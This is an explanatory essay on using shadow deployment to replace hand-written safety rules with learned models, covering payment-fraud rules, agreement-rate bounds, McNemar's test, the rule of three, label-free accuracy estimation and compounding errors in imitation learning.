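# Replacing Hand-Written Safety Rules with Learned Models: What Shadow Deployment Can Prove

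## How shadow deployment works and why safety rules are replaced

Shadow deployment means running a new model on live inputs and logging its outputs while the existing system stays in control. Teams use it to test replacements for components whose mistakes have serious consequences, such as those that brake a car, stop a payment or raise an alarm about a patient. Hospitals usually call it a silent trial, because staff do not see the model's output. The existing system is often a rule baseline, which is a hand-written, deterministic component that always gives the same output for the same input.

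Card payments offer a small example. Online shoppers enter the CVC, the three- or four-digit number printed on the card, and the card's issuer checks it. The payments company Stripe lets merchants turn on a rule for failed checks. The older version is one line: if CVC verification fails, block the payment. This is stricter than the issuer, which weighs many factors and may approve the payment anyway. Stripe's merchant guide, *Fraud prevention rules*, also describes a newer version, which new customers have seen since 17 December 2024. It blocks a payment that fails the check unless Stripe's learned risk model rates the payment as low risk.

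The two versions disagree only on payments with a failed check and a low score, which the old rule blocks and the new one lets through. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which both give the same answer. Because the new version never blocks a payment that the old one allows, it can add misses (dangerous cases let through) but not false alarms (harmless cases stopped). A model that made the whole decision by scoring every payment from scratch could add both.

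### What rules offer, and why teams give them up

Anyone can read the CVC rule and predict what it will do. Merchants write their own Stripe rules as an action followed by a condition, and Stripe evaluates allow rules first, then block rules, then rules that send a payment to a human reviewer. A change log records who edited a rule and how it read before and after. Rules are fast as well as legible, and for those reasons expert-written logical expressions remain the main defence against payment fraud at the company that *SAT-BO* (2025) describes. Learned models are less legible. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the company's fraud system, acknowledges that all such models are black boxes to an extent and that deep neural networks are worse than most.

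Hand-written rules become harder to maintain as they accumulate. Stripe allows a merchant up to 200 rules for transactions. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes two online merchants whose rules could accept, decline or flag the same payment at once, so each rule needed a priority to settle conflicts. Nobody can judge one of these rules by itself, because switching off a high-priority rule lets a lower one act in its place. The researchers used recorded transactions to search for rules that the merchants could do without. One merchant had 193 rules, and the search removed about half of them while keeping 95% of the original recall, the share of fraud that the system catches. The other merchant could drop about 80% of its rules without raising the rate of false alarms. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Martin Zinkevich advises engineers at Google to launch with a simple hand-written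 heuristic and switch to machine learning before the heuristic gets complicated, because "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable".

Rules also cover only what their writers foresaw. Network operators once identified traffic by port number, since each application used its registered port. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how this stopped working once applications of every kind moved onto the same web protocols and began to pick ports dynamically. Fraudsters change their methods deliberately, and *SAT-BO* notes that teams typically write a new rule only after a fraud has exposed the gap.

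False alarms are another problem. Roughly one payment in a thousand at Stripe is fraudulent, and the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Per million payments, that is about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked. Rules that test one feature at a time tend to raise more false alarms. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), on finding bank accounts that launder money for others, reports that the yield of alerts rose from 61% to over 89% when a model replaced rules, and that tightening one rule had often meant loosening another to keep coverage.

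Most of these figures come from teams presenting the replacement, and a neglected rule set is easy to outperform. The result from Aparício and colleagues suggests a remedy that takes less work, which is to prune the rules. Models seldom replace rules completely. Zinkevich recommends keeping a good old rule as a filter in front of the model or feeding its output to the model as an input. Stripe's newer CVC rule also combines the two approaches, using a hand-written condition to select payments and a model to decide which of them to exempt.

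### A shadow run, step by step

Engineers used shadow deployment on ordinary software before they applied it to learned models. The consultancy Thoughtworks lists it as *parallel run with reconciliation* (2020), a way of replacing legacy code. It is related to differential testing, in which engineers give two implementations the same input and treat any difference in output as a possible fault. The software host GitHub released a small library for the purpose, *Scientist* (2015), after years of rewriting critical parts of its own site.

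1. Copy the input. The application can pass each live case to both components, or a load balancer can fork the traffic before it reaches them. christophergs (2019), in *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode*, gives an invented but realistic case of what this step is for: a bank's new credit model receives an outdated version of one input, every test passes, and for three months thousands of borrowers get slightly wrong interest rates.

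2. Run both components. Where speed matters, the model runs asynchronously, so that a slow answer from it cannot hold up the real decision. GitHub's library runs old and new code in random order, times both and handles any exceptions, as InfoQ (2016) describes.

3. Keep the model's output from causing any action. The library always returns the old code's result. That is not enough if the new code does something on its way to an answer, and its maintainers warned, in CIO's *GitHub’s Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, against using it on any code with side effects, such as writing to the shared database. A forked payment request must not charge the customer twice or send two emails.

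4. Log both answers with their context: the input, the features computed from it, the time, the rule that fired and the version of the model. Without the version number nobody can later tell which model gave which answer.

5. Compare. The differences need reading as well as counting, because a broken data feed and a better judgement look alike in a total. Staff can also grade a sample. The engineer nlathia, in *Shadow mode deployments*, describes text classifiers meant to trigger automatic replies to customers. In shadow the system sent no replies and instead created grading tasks for staff, who had figures for precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall within days.

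6. Wait for outcomes. A disputed payment comes to light after the sale, when the cardholder complains. For a payment that the rule blocked, no complaint can ever come, so the log fills up with selective labels, outcomes that exist only for cases the existing system allowed to proceed.

How long a shadow deployment needs to run depends on traffic. A few hours may be enough for a busy website, according to christophergs, while a quiet or delicate system may need months, long enough to include weekends, nights or a change of season. Copying all traffic to the shadow model can double the computing capacity a team needs at peak times. Errors in the shadow model should not alert the on-call engineer, but the filter that blocks those alerts must still let real ones through.

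### From replay to full control

A new model usually goes through four stages. The team replays historical cases through it, runs it in shadow, lets it decide a small share of live cases in a canary release, and then gives it full control. Stripe offers all four stages in one product for the rules that merchants write themselves. A simulation shows what a rule would have done to the last six months of payments. With its traffic allocation at 0%, the rule runs in shadow and Stripe reports what would have happened. At 5% it acts on one matching payment in twenty, and at 100% on all of them. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the same order for the company's models. Over 75% of Uber's critical online uses had shadow testing in 2025, and the system automatically returns to the previous version if a canary goes wrong.

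Replaying past cases takes little effort, and their outcomes are already known, but it can only test a model on cases someone has already identified. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) replayed 28 known cases of attackers misusing the products of the security company CrowdStrike, where the team worked. The model caught 11 of them (39%), and the high-priority alert rules caught one (4%). With so few cases, the uncertainty is wide (24% to 58% for the model), and the team had tuned the model's weights on the same data.

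They then ran the model on live data for five months. Investigators received the model's alerts and followed them up, so the run was not silent. The model raised 173 alerts, of which 23 proved to be real abuse (13.3% precision), while the rules raised 1,925, of which 71 did (3.7%). The live run could not measure recall, because nobody knew how much abuse both had missed. It did show that 19 of the model's 23 finds were missing from the queue of high and critical rule alerts, which the replay could not show. But the rules still produced three times as many confirmed finds, and the overlap seems to have been small, so a team that switched them off because of their lower precision might have lost most of those 71.

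Live input brings surprises even to a component that has passed every offline test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor that checks a language-model agent's output for signs of fabrication. Offline it had caught six planted faults out of six and raised no false alarm on four clean samples. On its first live run in shadow, a signal that looks for repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources repeat quite properly. The fault would have recurred every day. The team fixed it within hours, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing once. Those quiet days are good evidence that the false alarm was gone and no evidence at all that the monitor catches real fabrications in live use. (The faulty signal was itself a hand-written rule. Shadow runs are as useful for rules as for models.)

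Realistic timing also requires live conditions. In an experiment on upgrades to AI components, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that tests in an isolated sandbox accounted for 60% of the regressions detected and shadow deployment for the other 40%. The split depends on the mix of faults in the experiment. Unstable retry behaviour never appeared in the sandbox, because retries have little chance to become unstable without live timing.

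A shadow run cannot show what happens when the model's decisions take effect. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, describes a canary as a change that goes live for part of a service for a limited time so that engineers can evaluate it. If the model approves a shopper whom the old rule would have blocked, the purchase goes through and the merchant learns whether it was fraud. People also react to live decisions. Blocked customers try again, so Stripe treats every retry of a payment the same way as the first attempt; otherwise a fraudster facing a 5% block could resubmit the payment. Some teams will not let a model make even a small share of real decisions, and nlathia names fraud monitoring as a field where cases are few and each one matters. Giving the model full control also shows the team how it handles the rarest cases and how everyone affected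 slowly adapts. The team can then no longer compare the model with the old rules unless it keeps those rules running in shadow.

### Rule, human or outcome

A log of shadow answers is of little use until someone chooses a standard to compare them with. There are three possible standards, and reports often switch between them.

Comparing a model with the rule baseline shows how closely the model reproduces the rule, including the rule's errors. This is useful to a team porting a rule it trusts, but much less useful to a team replacing a rule because it is bad. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) gives three sample records from a system that chooses among outside service providers. On a normal day, the shadow recommendation matched the conventional routing. In two incidents, the conventional routing kept sending requests to a provider whose service had degraded,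 while the shadow system recommended another. The shadow system would therefore score only one out of three on agreement, even though it was built to depart from the conventional routing in cases like these two.

Comparing a shadow model's output with staff decisions shows whether the model would do what staff do, while comparing it with later outcomes shows whether its predictions were correct. The two results can differ widely. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while the existing process continued to determine who received rental assistance. Only 12 of the 100 received it, so the model's list overlapped little with the caseworkers' choices. Over the next twelve months, however, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and using the list would have brought help to 17 people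 whom the existing process missed. The count of 22 may understate the model's accuracy, because the assistance may have kept some of the 12 out of the services even though the model was right about their risk.

Payment data often mix the three. Aparício and colleagues used fraud labels that came partly from cardholders' disputes, which are outcomes, and partly from analysts' decisions, which are human actions. One merchant also had about 14 times as many automatically declined payments as confirmed frauds. The researchers excluded the declined payments from training because a system that treats its own refusals as proven fraud learns to repeat them, even when they were wrong.

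The choice of what to measure the model against also affects the agreement gate, a condition that the agreement rate or the disagreements must satisfy before the model may decide. A gate such as "at least 99% agreement over 30 days" measures similarity to the rule. "No payment that the rule blocked and the model would have passed turns out to be fraud" sounds stricter and depends on outcomes, but the log doesn't contain outcomes for blocked payments. The routing team instead required its shadow recommendations to fit the known periods of degraded service and avoid any provider that was cut off or over quota, and operators reviewed them before the system went live.

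## Theory: what an agreement rate proves when each case stands alone

A model can do better or worse than the rule it shadows only on cases where their answers differ. Their agreement rate is therefore some evidence of how the two compare, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The arithmetic applies to yes-or-no decisions where every case has a correct answer and no decision affects a later case. Decisions in live systems often do affect later cases, but agreement rates have serious limits as evidence even when cases are independent.

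### The agreement bounds

Suppose the model and the rule disagree on a share d of all cases. Wherever they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases add the same amount to each error rate. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let x be the share of all cases on which only the model is wrong, and y the share on which only the rule is wrong. Then d = x + y, and the model's error rate minus the rule's is x − y. Neither x nor y can be negative, so the gap cannot be larger than the sum:

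|model's error rate − rule's error rate| ≤ d

If a bank knows that its rule is wrong on 2% of cases and finds that the model disagrees with the rule on 0.5%, the model must be wrong on between 1.5% and 2.5%. Without the rule's error rate, the bank cannot put a useful upper limit on the model's. Disagreement still proves that errors exist. The two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate d, so at least one of the systems is wrong on d/2 of cases or more. Agreement does not prove that either system is ever right, since both can give the same wrong answer on every case.

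Teams replacing a safety rule usually care more about misses than about errors in total, and for misses there is a one-sided version. Take any dangerous case that the model passes. If the rule passed it too, it is one of the rule's own misses. If the rule flagged it, it belongs to the pile of cases that the rule flagged and the model passed. There is no other possibility, so:

model's misses ≤ rule's misses + cases the rule flagged and the model passed

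From the shadow log, a team can count the cases that the rule flagged and the model passed, without labelling any of them. Cases that the model flagged and the rule passed cannot add misses, so the calculation can leave them out. If the first count is zero, the model caught everything in the log that the rule caught. But the bound also includes the rule's own misses, which cannot be counted from the log. Agreement can therefore show that the model misses few more cases than the rule, but not how many the rule misses.

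### A million cases

In a hypothetical set of a million cases, 1,000 are dangerous. The rule flags 5,000 cases and catches 800 of the dangerous ones. It misses 200 and raises 4,200 false alarms, for a total of 4,400 errors.

A model that never flags anything agrees with the rule on the 995,000 cases that the rule passes, or 99.5%, but catches no dangerous cases. It would pass a gate of 99% agreement. It also makes fewer errors than the rule, 1,000 against 4,400, because harmless cases are so common that a system can have few total errors while missing every dangerous case. The first bound holds, since the error counts differ by 3,400 and the systems disagree on 5,000 cases, but it doesn't reveal this problem. The one-sided bound does reveal that the model's safety is unproven, because it only limits the model's misses to 5,200 in a set with 1,000 dangerous cases.

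A second model disagrees with the rule much less often. It passes 100 cases that the rule flagged, 20 of them dangerous, and flags 500 that the rule passed, 60 of them dangerous. The two disagree on 600 cases, for an agreement rate of 99.94%. The model catches 800 − 20 + 60 = 840 dangerous cases and misses 160, well below the one-sided bound of 200 + 100 = 300.

A perfect detector, which flags the 1,000 dangerous cases and nothing else, disagrees with the rule on the 4,400 cases that the rule gets wrong.

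| | Flagged | Dangerous cases caught | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Agreement with the rule | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 5,000 | 800 | 200 | 4,200 | 4,400 | 100% | 1 |
| Model that never flags | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 99.50% | 0 |
| Second model | 5,400 | 840 | 160 | 4,560 | 4,720 | 99.94% | 0.94 |
| Perfect detector | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.56% | 0.27 |

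The useless model and the perfect one differ in agreement by 0.06 percentage points. A disagreement rate of 0.5% is five times the share of dangerous cases, so a model could miss all of them and still stay within that rate. Before setting a gate, a team needs at least a rough idea of how rare dangerous cases are.

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is the usual correction for chance agreement, which is the rate two systems would reach if each flagged its usual share of cases at random. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The rule passes 99.5% of cases and the first model passes all of them, so their chance agreement is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 99.5%. Their observed agreement is also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. For the second model, chance agreement is about 98.97% and kappa is (0.9994 − 0.98965) / (1 − 0.98965), or about 0.94.

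When danger is rare, kappa is a better statistic to report than raw agreement because a model that never flags cannot score well on it. But kappa still measures how closely a model matches the rule. The perfect detector scores 0.27, far below the second model, because it doesn't repeat the rule's 4,200 false alarms. An exact copy of the rule would score 1, even though it would miss 200 dangerous cases.

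### Labelling the disagreements

To find out which system is better, somebody has to label only the cases on which the two disagree, because the cases on which they agree affect both systems' scores equally. For the rule and the second model, that means labelling 600 of the million cases. The labels show that the model catches 60 dangerous cases that the rule misses and misses 20 that the rule catches, a net gain of 40 dangerous cases caught.

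McNemar's test checks whether the 60 to 20 split could be luck, using only the 80 dangerous cases on which the two systems differ. If neither system were better at catching danger, these cases would split like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, and a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about eight times in a million. A 95% interval for the net gain runs from about 23 to 57 cases.

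The evidence is this strong because both systems ran on the same inputs. If the team had tested them on separate batches with 1,000 dangerous cases in each, the same catch rates of 80% and 84% would have given weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02. This gives shadow deployment a statistical advantage over comparing the rule's results from last year with the model's results from this year.

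The test assumes that the 80 cases are independent. Sixty payments from one batch of stolen cards are closer to one piece of evidence than to sixty, and a team that counts them separately will be far too confident. The result also depends on which errors the team counts. Over all 600 disagreements, the model is right on 140 (the 60 dangerous cases plus 80 harmless ones it rightly passed) and the rule on 460. The same test then gives a statistic of about 171 in favour of the rule. Both results are correct, because the model catches more dangerous cases but raises nine extra false alarms for each extra catch. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

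Labelled disagreements cannot measure how good either system is. In this example, both systems pass the same 140 dangerous cases, so none of these appears as a disagreement. If they shared 10,000 misses, the disagreement log would still show the same 60 and 20, but the gain of 40 would be trivial.

Labelling every case that either system flags would still miss the dangerous cases that neither flags. It would find 860 dangerous cases, of which the second model catches 840. A team that treated those 860 as the total would put the model's recall at 98%, when it is actually 84%.

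### The rule of three

The missing information is in the 994,500 cases that both systems passed. A team can label a random sample of them, but only 140 are dangerous (about one in 7,100), so the sample will often contain none. A sample with none still gives an upper bound on the rate. If an event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the event never occurs in n cases, the team can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

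If the team labels 3,000 of the cases that both systems passed, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding nothing dangerous. In that event, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous cases, or about 995 shared misses, and the second model's recall at that limit would be 45%. The team still couldn't tell whether the model is a good detector or a poor one. It would have to label about 21,000 cases to expect to find even three of the shared misses.

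To limit the miss rate, the n in the formula must count only dangerous cases. A shadow run of 10,000 cases at these rates contains about ten. If the model catches all ten, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 26% (the shortcut 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly off with so few cases). To lower the limit to 1%, the model would have to catch all of 300 dangerous cases. That would take a run of about 300,000 cases, and someone would have to know which of them are dangerous.

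Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Road deaths in the United States are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its operator needs 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, explains this figure. It again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

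Proving an improvement takes many more miles; RAND estimates 5 billion for a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, and a count of 44 varies by six or seven through chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair for counts that low, but it matters less at 44 expected deaths. It does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution.

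Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is better to ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence they already had. This approach is more realistic, and it applies equally to a model with a long record of offline tests, but the team has to say how strong the earlier evidence was, which is easy to exaggerate. The post still defends the simpler calculation as a check on over-optimistic claims, because the calculation assumes the best possible conditions, including that nothing changes while the evidence accumulates. Strictly speaking, retraining the model halfway through a shadow run therefore splits it into two short runs.

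### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, and researchers have long tried to do without them. In 1979 Dawid and Skene studied how to rate doctors who review the same patient files when nobody knows the right answers. Later methods estimate the accuracy of several classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories) from how often they agree. If such a method worked for a rule and its replacement, a shadow log would be enough to measure the accuracy of both.

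Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from an equation that holds for any two yes-or-no classifiers. They agree when neither is wrong or both are, so:

agreement = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2 × e12

Here e1 and e2 are the two error rates and e12 is the share of cases on which both are wrong. (The first agreement bound follows from this equation too, because e12 cannot exceed either e1 or e2.) A log supplies the agreement and leaves three unknowns. If the errors are independent, e12 equals e1 × e2, and the equation simplifies to:

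2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2)

That is still one equation with two unknowns, so a rule and one model are not enough. Adding a third classifier gives three pairs, and so three equations for three unknown error rates. If the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then (1 − 2e1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the first classifier's error rate, e1, is 10%. The other two error rates are 20% and 30%. The square root has a second solution, with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, which fits the log equally well. To exclude it, one has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) finds that logical constraints can sometimes remove this ambiguity. For example, if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another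 calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

The 2014 experiments tested the method on classifiers that predict whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "beverage". Each of the 15 categories had about 20,000 labelled examples, and the researchers used the labels only to check the estimates. With three classifiers and the assumption of independent errors, the estimated error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. This is a poor result, because true error rates were below 10% in several categories. The classifiers used different evidence (adjectives near the phrase, verbs, surrounding words), and their builders had tried to make the errors independent. Even so, a measure of dependence that would be zero if the errors were independent was 8.18.

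A relaxed version of the method drops the assumption and picks, from all the sets of error rates that fit the observed agreement, the one with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, this cut the average deviation to 0.49 points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the relaxed method was off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight. Least dependence is a reasonable guess when the classifiers are built from different evidence, but it cannot be confirmed from the log.

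*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) also objects to the exact solution for three classifiers. It accepts the general equation but rejects the step from independent errors to e12 = e1 × e2. Independence usually means that, among cases with the same true answer, one classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. If two detectors have the rule's error rates from the million-case example and are independent in this sense, each misses 20% of the 1,000 dangerous cases, and 40 are missed by both. Each raises a false alarm on 0.42% of the harmless cases, and about 18 trigger false alarms from both. That makes about 58 joint errors, while multiplying the overall error rates predicts 19. Joint errors are more common than predicted because dangerous cases are harder for both detectors.

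The objection is right on this point, and it is serious for safety decisions because their miss rates and false-alarm rates usually differ widely. The 2014 algebra is still valid for classifiers whose overall errors are independent, for instance if each errs equally often on dangerous and harmless cases. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that the formula contains a square root, so it usually gives an irrational number, although the error rate on a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. That argument is weaker, because Platanios and colleagues were estimating an underlying probability, which need not be such a ratio.

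*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids the problem by treating the two kinds of error separately. The method estimates each classifier's recall (also called sensitivity) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it passes) from covariances, which measure how much more often two classifiers flag the same case than they would by chance. If errors are independent given the true answer, each covariance is the product of one number per classifier and a factor that depends on how common dangerous cases are. Three classifiers are enough to separate these numbers, and the covariance of all three together shows how common dangerous cases are. The method also assumes that cases are independent draws from one population and that more than half the classifiers beat chance.

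The method is fragile when dangerous cases are rare. With one dangerous case in a thousand, the factor is about 250 times smaller than with an even split. A million cases are enough to keep random noise manageable, but shared false alarms remain a problem. If two detectors are as good as the rule and each raises 4,200 false alarms, sharing about 630 more of them than chance predicts would double the covariance, and the method would overestimate the detectors' skill. Detectors that rely on similar inputs could easily share that many, and even separately written programs tend to fail on the same cases.

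The log can sometimes warn a team that the assumption of independent errors has failed. In his own algebraic method, which also needs three classifiers, Corrada-Emmanuel treats impossible results, such as an accuracy above 100%, as a sign that errors are correlated. Majority voting gives no such warning, because the accuracies it implies always look plausible. But correlated classifiers can also produce plausible results under his method, and none of his experiments contained a test with fully independent errors. A second paper, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), gives the example of one classifier answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for which there are 167,668,501 possible combinations of true answers and scores. The classifier's responses reduce these to about a quarter of a million. Anyone can then check without an answer key whether a claimed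 accuracy is among the remaining combinations, but finding out which combination is true requires the key.

### Models trained on the rule's decisions

The easiest way to get training data for a replacement is to use the rule's past decisions as labels. But the model then learns the rule's mistakes too, which is why Aparício and colleagues left automatically declined payments out of their training data. In the million-case example, a model that fit these labels perfectly would reproduce all 200 misses and all 4,200 false alarms. The chance that the rule and the model are both wrong would equal the rule's error rate, 0.44%, rather than the roughly 0.002% expected if their errors were independent.

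The three-classifier formula gives misleading results for such a model. Suppose the model agrees with the rule on 99.94% of cases and makes as many errors as the rule does, and the third classifier is a perfect detector that agrees with each of them on 99.56%. The formula gives the rule and the model an error rate of 0.03%, when the true rate is 0.44%, and gives the perfect detector an error rate of 0.41%. This happens because the rule and the model make most of the same mistakes, and the formula treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. Adding more models trained on the same decisions makes the problem worse.

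*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with "check models", which engineers train to estimate another model's accuracy from the disagreements between the two. A check model that learned from the same data can make similar mistakes, so the estimate is too high. The paper's remedy is to train a group of models, treat the cases where the group disagrees with the original model as probable errors, and retrain the group to find more. On the image dataset iWildCam, one version of this method cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. The method depends on the group being either right or divided on the cases that the original model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues had correctly labelled training data, but models that all learned from a rule's decisions would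 tend to agree on the wrong answer where the rule is systematically mistaken, because each had learned that answer from the rule.

Less direct forms of copying also weaken the assumption. A model that takes the rule's output as an input, as Zinkevich recommends, will repeat some of the rule's errors. So will a model trained on the verdicts of analysts who saw only the cases the rule had flagged. High agreement is therefore easy to achieve in all these designs and is weak evidence that either system is right. A random sample of the cases both systems passed, labelled by people who have not seen either system's answer, avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large because dangerous cases are so rare.

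## Theory: what changes when decisions affect later cases and outcomes

The agreement bounds assume that the model will face the same kinds of cases as the log contains, and that somebody can find out the right answer to each. Both assumptions can fail when decisions affect later cases and outcomes. A car that brakes half a second later reaches the next junction at a different speed, so a model in control encounters situations that never arose under the old controller. And when the rule blocks a payment that the model would have passed, nobody learns whether passing it would have been right. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the other.

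### How small errors compound

Shadow deployment is an open-loop test, because the model's answers change nothing. In closed loop, its answers shape the situations it meets next. The best-known result on the gap between the two comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The expert may be a human driver or a hand-written controller. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert on an average share ε of steps in the situations that the expert produces. Then:

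model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

If an error affected only the step on which it occurred, errors would add at most Tε bad steps per run on average. With ε = 0.001 (99.9% agreement) and T = 100, Tε is 0.1, or one bad step in every ten runs, while T²ε is 10, or ten bad steps per run.

The model has learned only from situations the expert encountered. One error can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to err again, and in the worst case it never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the effect in that case. The chance of a first error at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total, are then bad. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this adds up to about 4.9 bad steps per run. The total reaches the full 10 only if the errors come early. For example, a model that errs on the first step of one run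 in ten, and never again on the expert's path, has the same average error rate of 0.001, but all 100 steps are bad in a tenth of its runs, which averages 10 per run.

So an agreement rate of 99.9% is compatible with an extra cost of either 0.1 or 10. It can rule out even less for longer tasks. At T = 1,000, the bound on the extra cost is 1,000, or one for every step. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

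*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in driving. A driver who is braking usually goes on braking, so a model that receives the previous action as an input learns to rely on it. Once the model is in control, if it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. The fault does not show up in a shadow log if the previous action in the log always comes from the existing controller. An extreme hypothetical case is a model that always repeats the previous action. If the rule starts braking once and stops once in 1,000 steps, the model agrees with it on 99.8% of them, yet it would never brake if it took control of a moving car that wasn't already braking.

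Open-loop results can even rank models in the wrong order. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured how strongly robot controllers reacted to errors in their readings of an object's position. The controller that reacted least looked the most robust in open loop but was the most fragile in closed loop. Across 16 controllers with perfect readings, success fell steeply as this reaction weakened (a rank correlation of 0.93). Presumably a controller that ignores wrong readings also ignores the correct ones it needs to fix its own mistakes. After calibrating the open-loop measure on closed-loop runs of other controllers, the researchers could still use it to predict a new controller's success without running that controller.

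### DAgger: training on the learner's own situations

More recordings of the expert may not help, because they show the same situations again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A learner first trains on recordings of the expert performing the task. The learner then takes control, and the expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new learner trains on the earlier data and these labels together, and the cycle repeats.

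The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve a learner that only copied, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled situations per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

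More expert data did not help the copying learner in either game, so the number of labels alone does not explain DAgger's advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar et al., 2026) measured that advantage with equal numbers of labels, using a simulated robot that pushes objects aside to reach a target. The learner succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from the expert's own runs, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels from situations the learner had reached. With four times as many labels from the expert's runs, it succeeded in only 78.8%.

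DAgger needs an expert that can answer in any situation the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues note that this is often impractical for people, who would have to give split-second commands to a machine that doesn't carry them out. A hand-written rule can label a million situations overnight, although its answers may be poor in situations its writers never foresaw. DAgger also needs the learner to act, which is harder to arrange because a shadow model by definition never acts. A team that wants this kind of data needs a simulator, a test track or some other place where the learner's mistakes do no harm.

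DAgger's guarantee also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. The extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover at once, u is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound returns to 10. Failing to brake just before a collision is a mistake of that kind. Better training data can make such mistakes rarer, but it doesn't reduce the harm each one does.

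### When errors do not compound

Quadratic growth is a worst case. It cannot occur when decisions don't affect later inputs, as when a filter checks unrelated payments. It is also limited when the existing controller already visits the situations the model will reach. A human driver who drifts and corrects provides many examples of recovery to learn from, while a very precise controller may provide almost none. Spencer and colleagues show that if the model reaches no situation more than C times as often as the existing controller does, the extra loss is at most uCTε. With u = 1 and C = 5, this bound is 0.5 in the example instead of 10.

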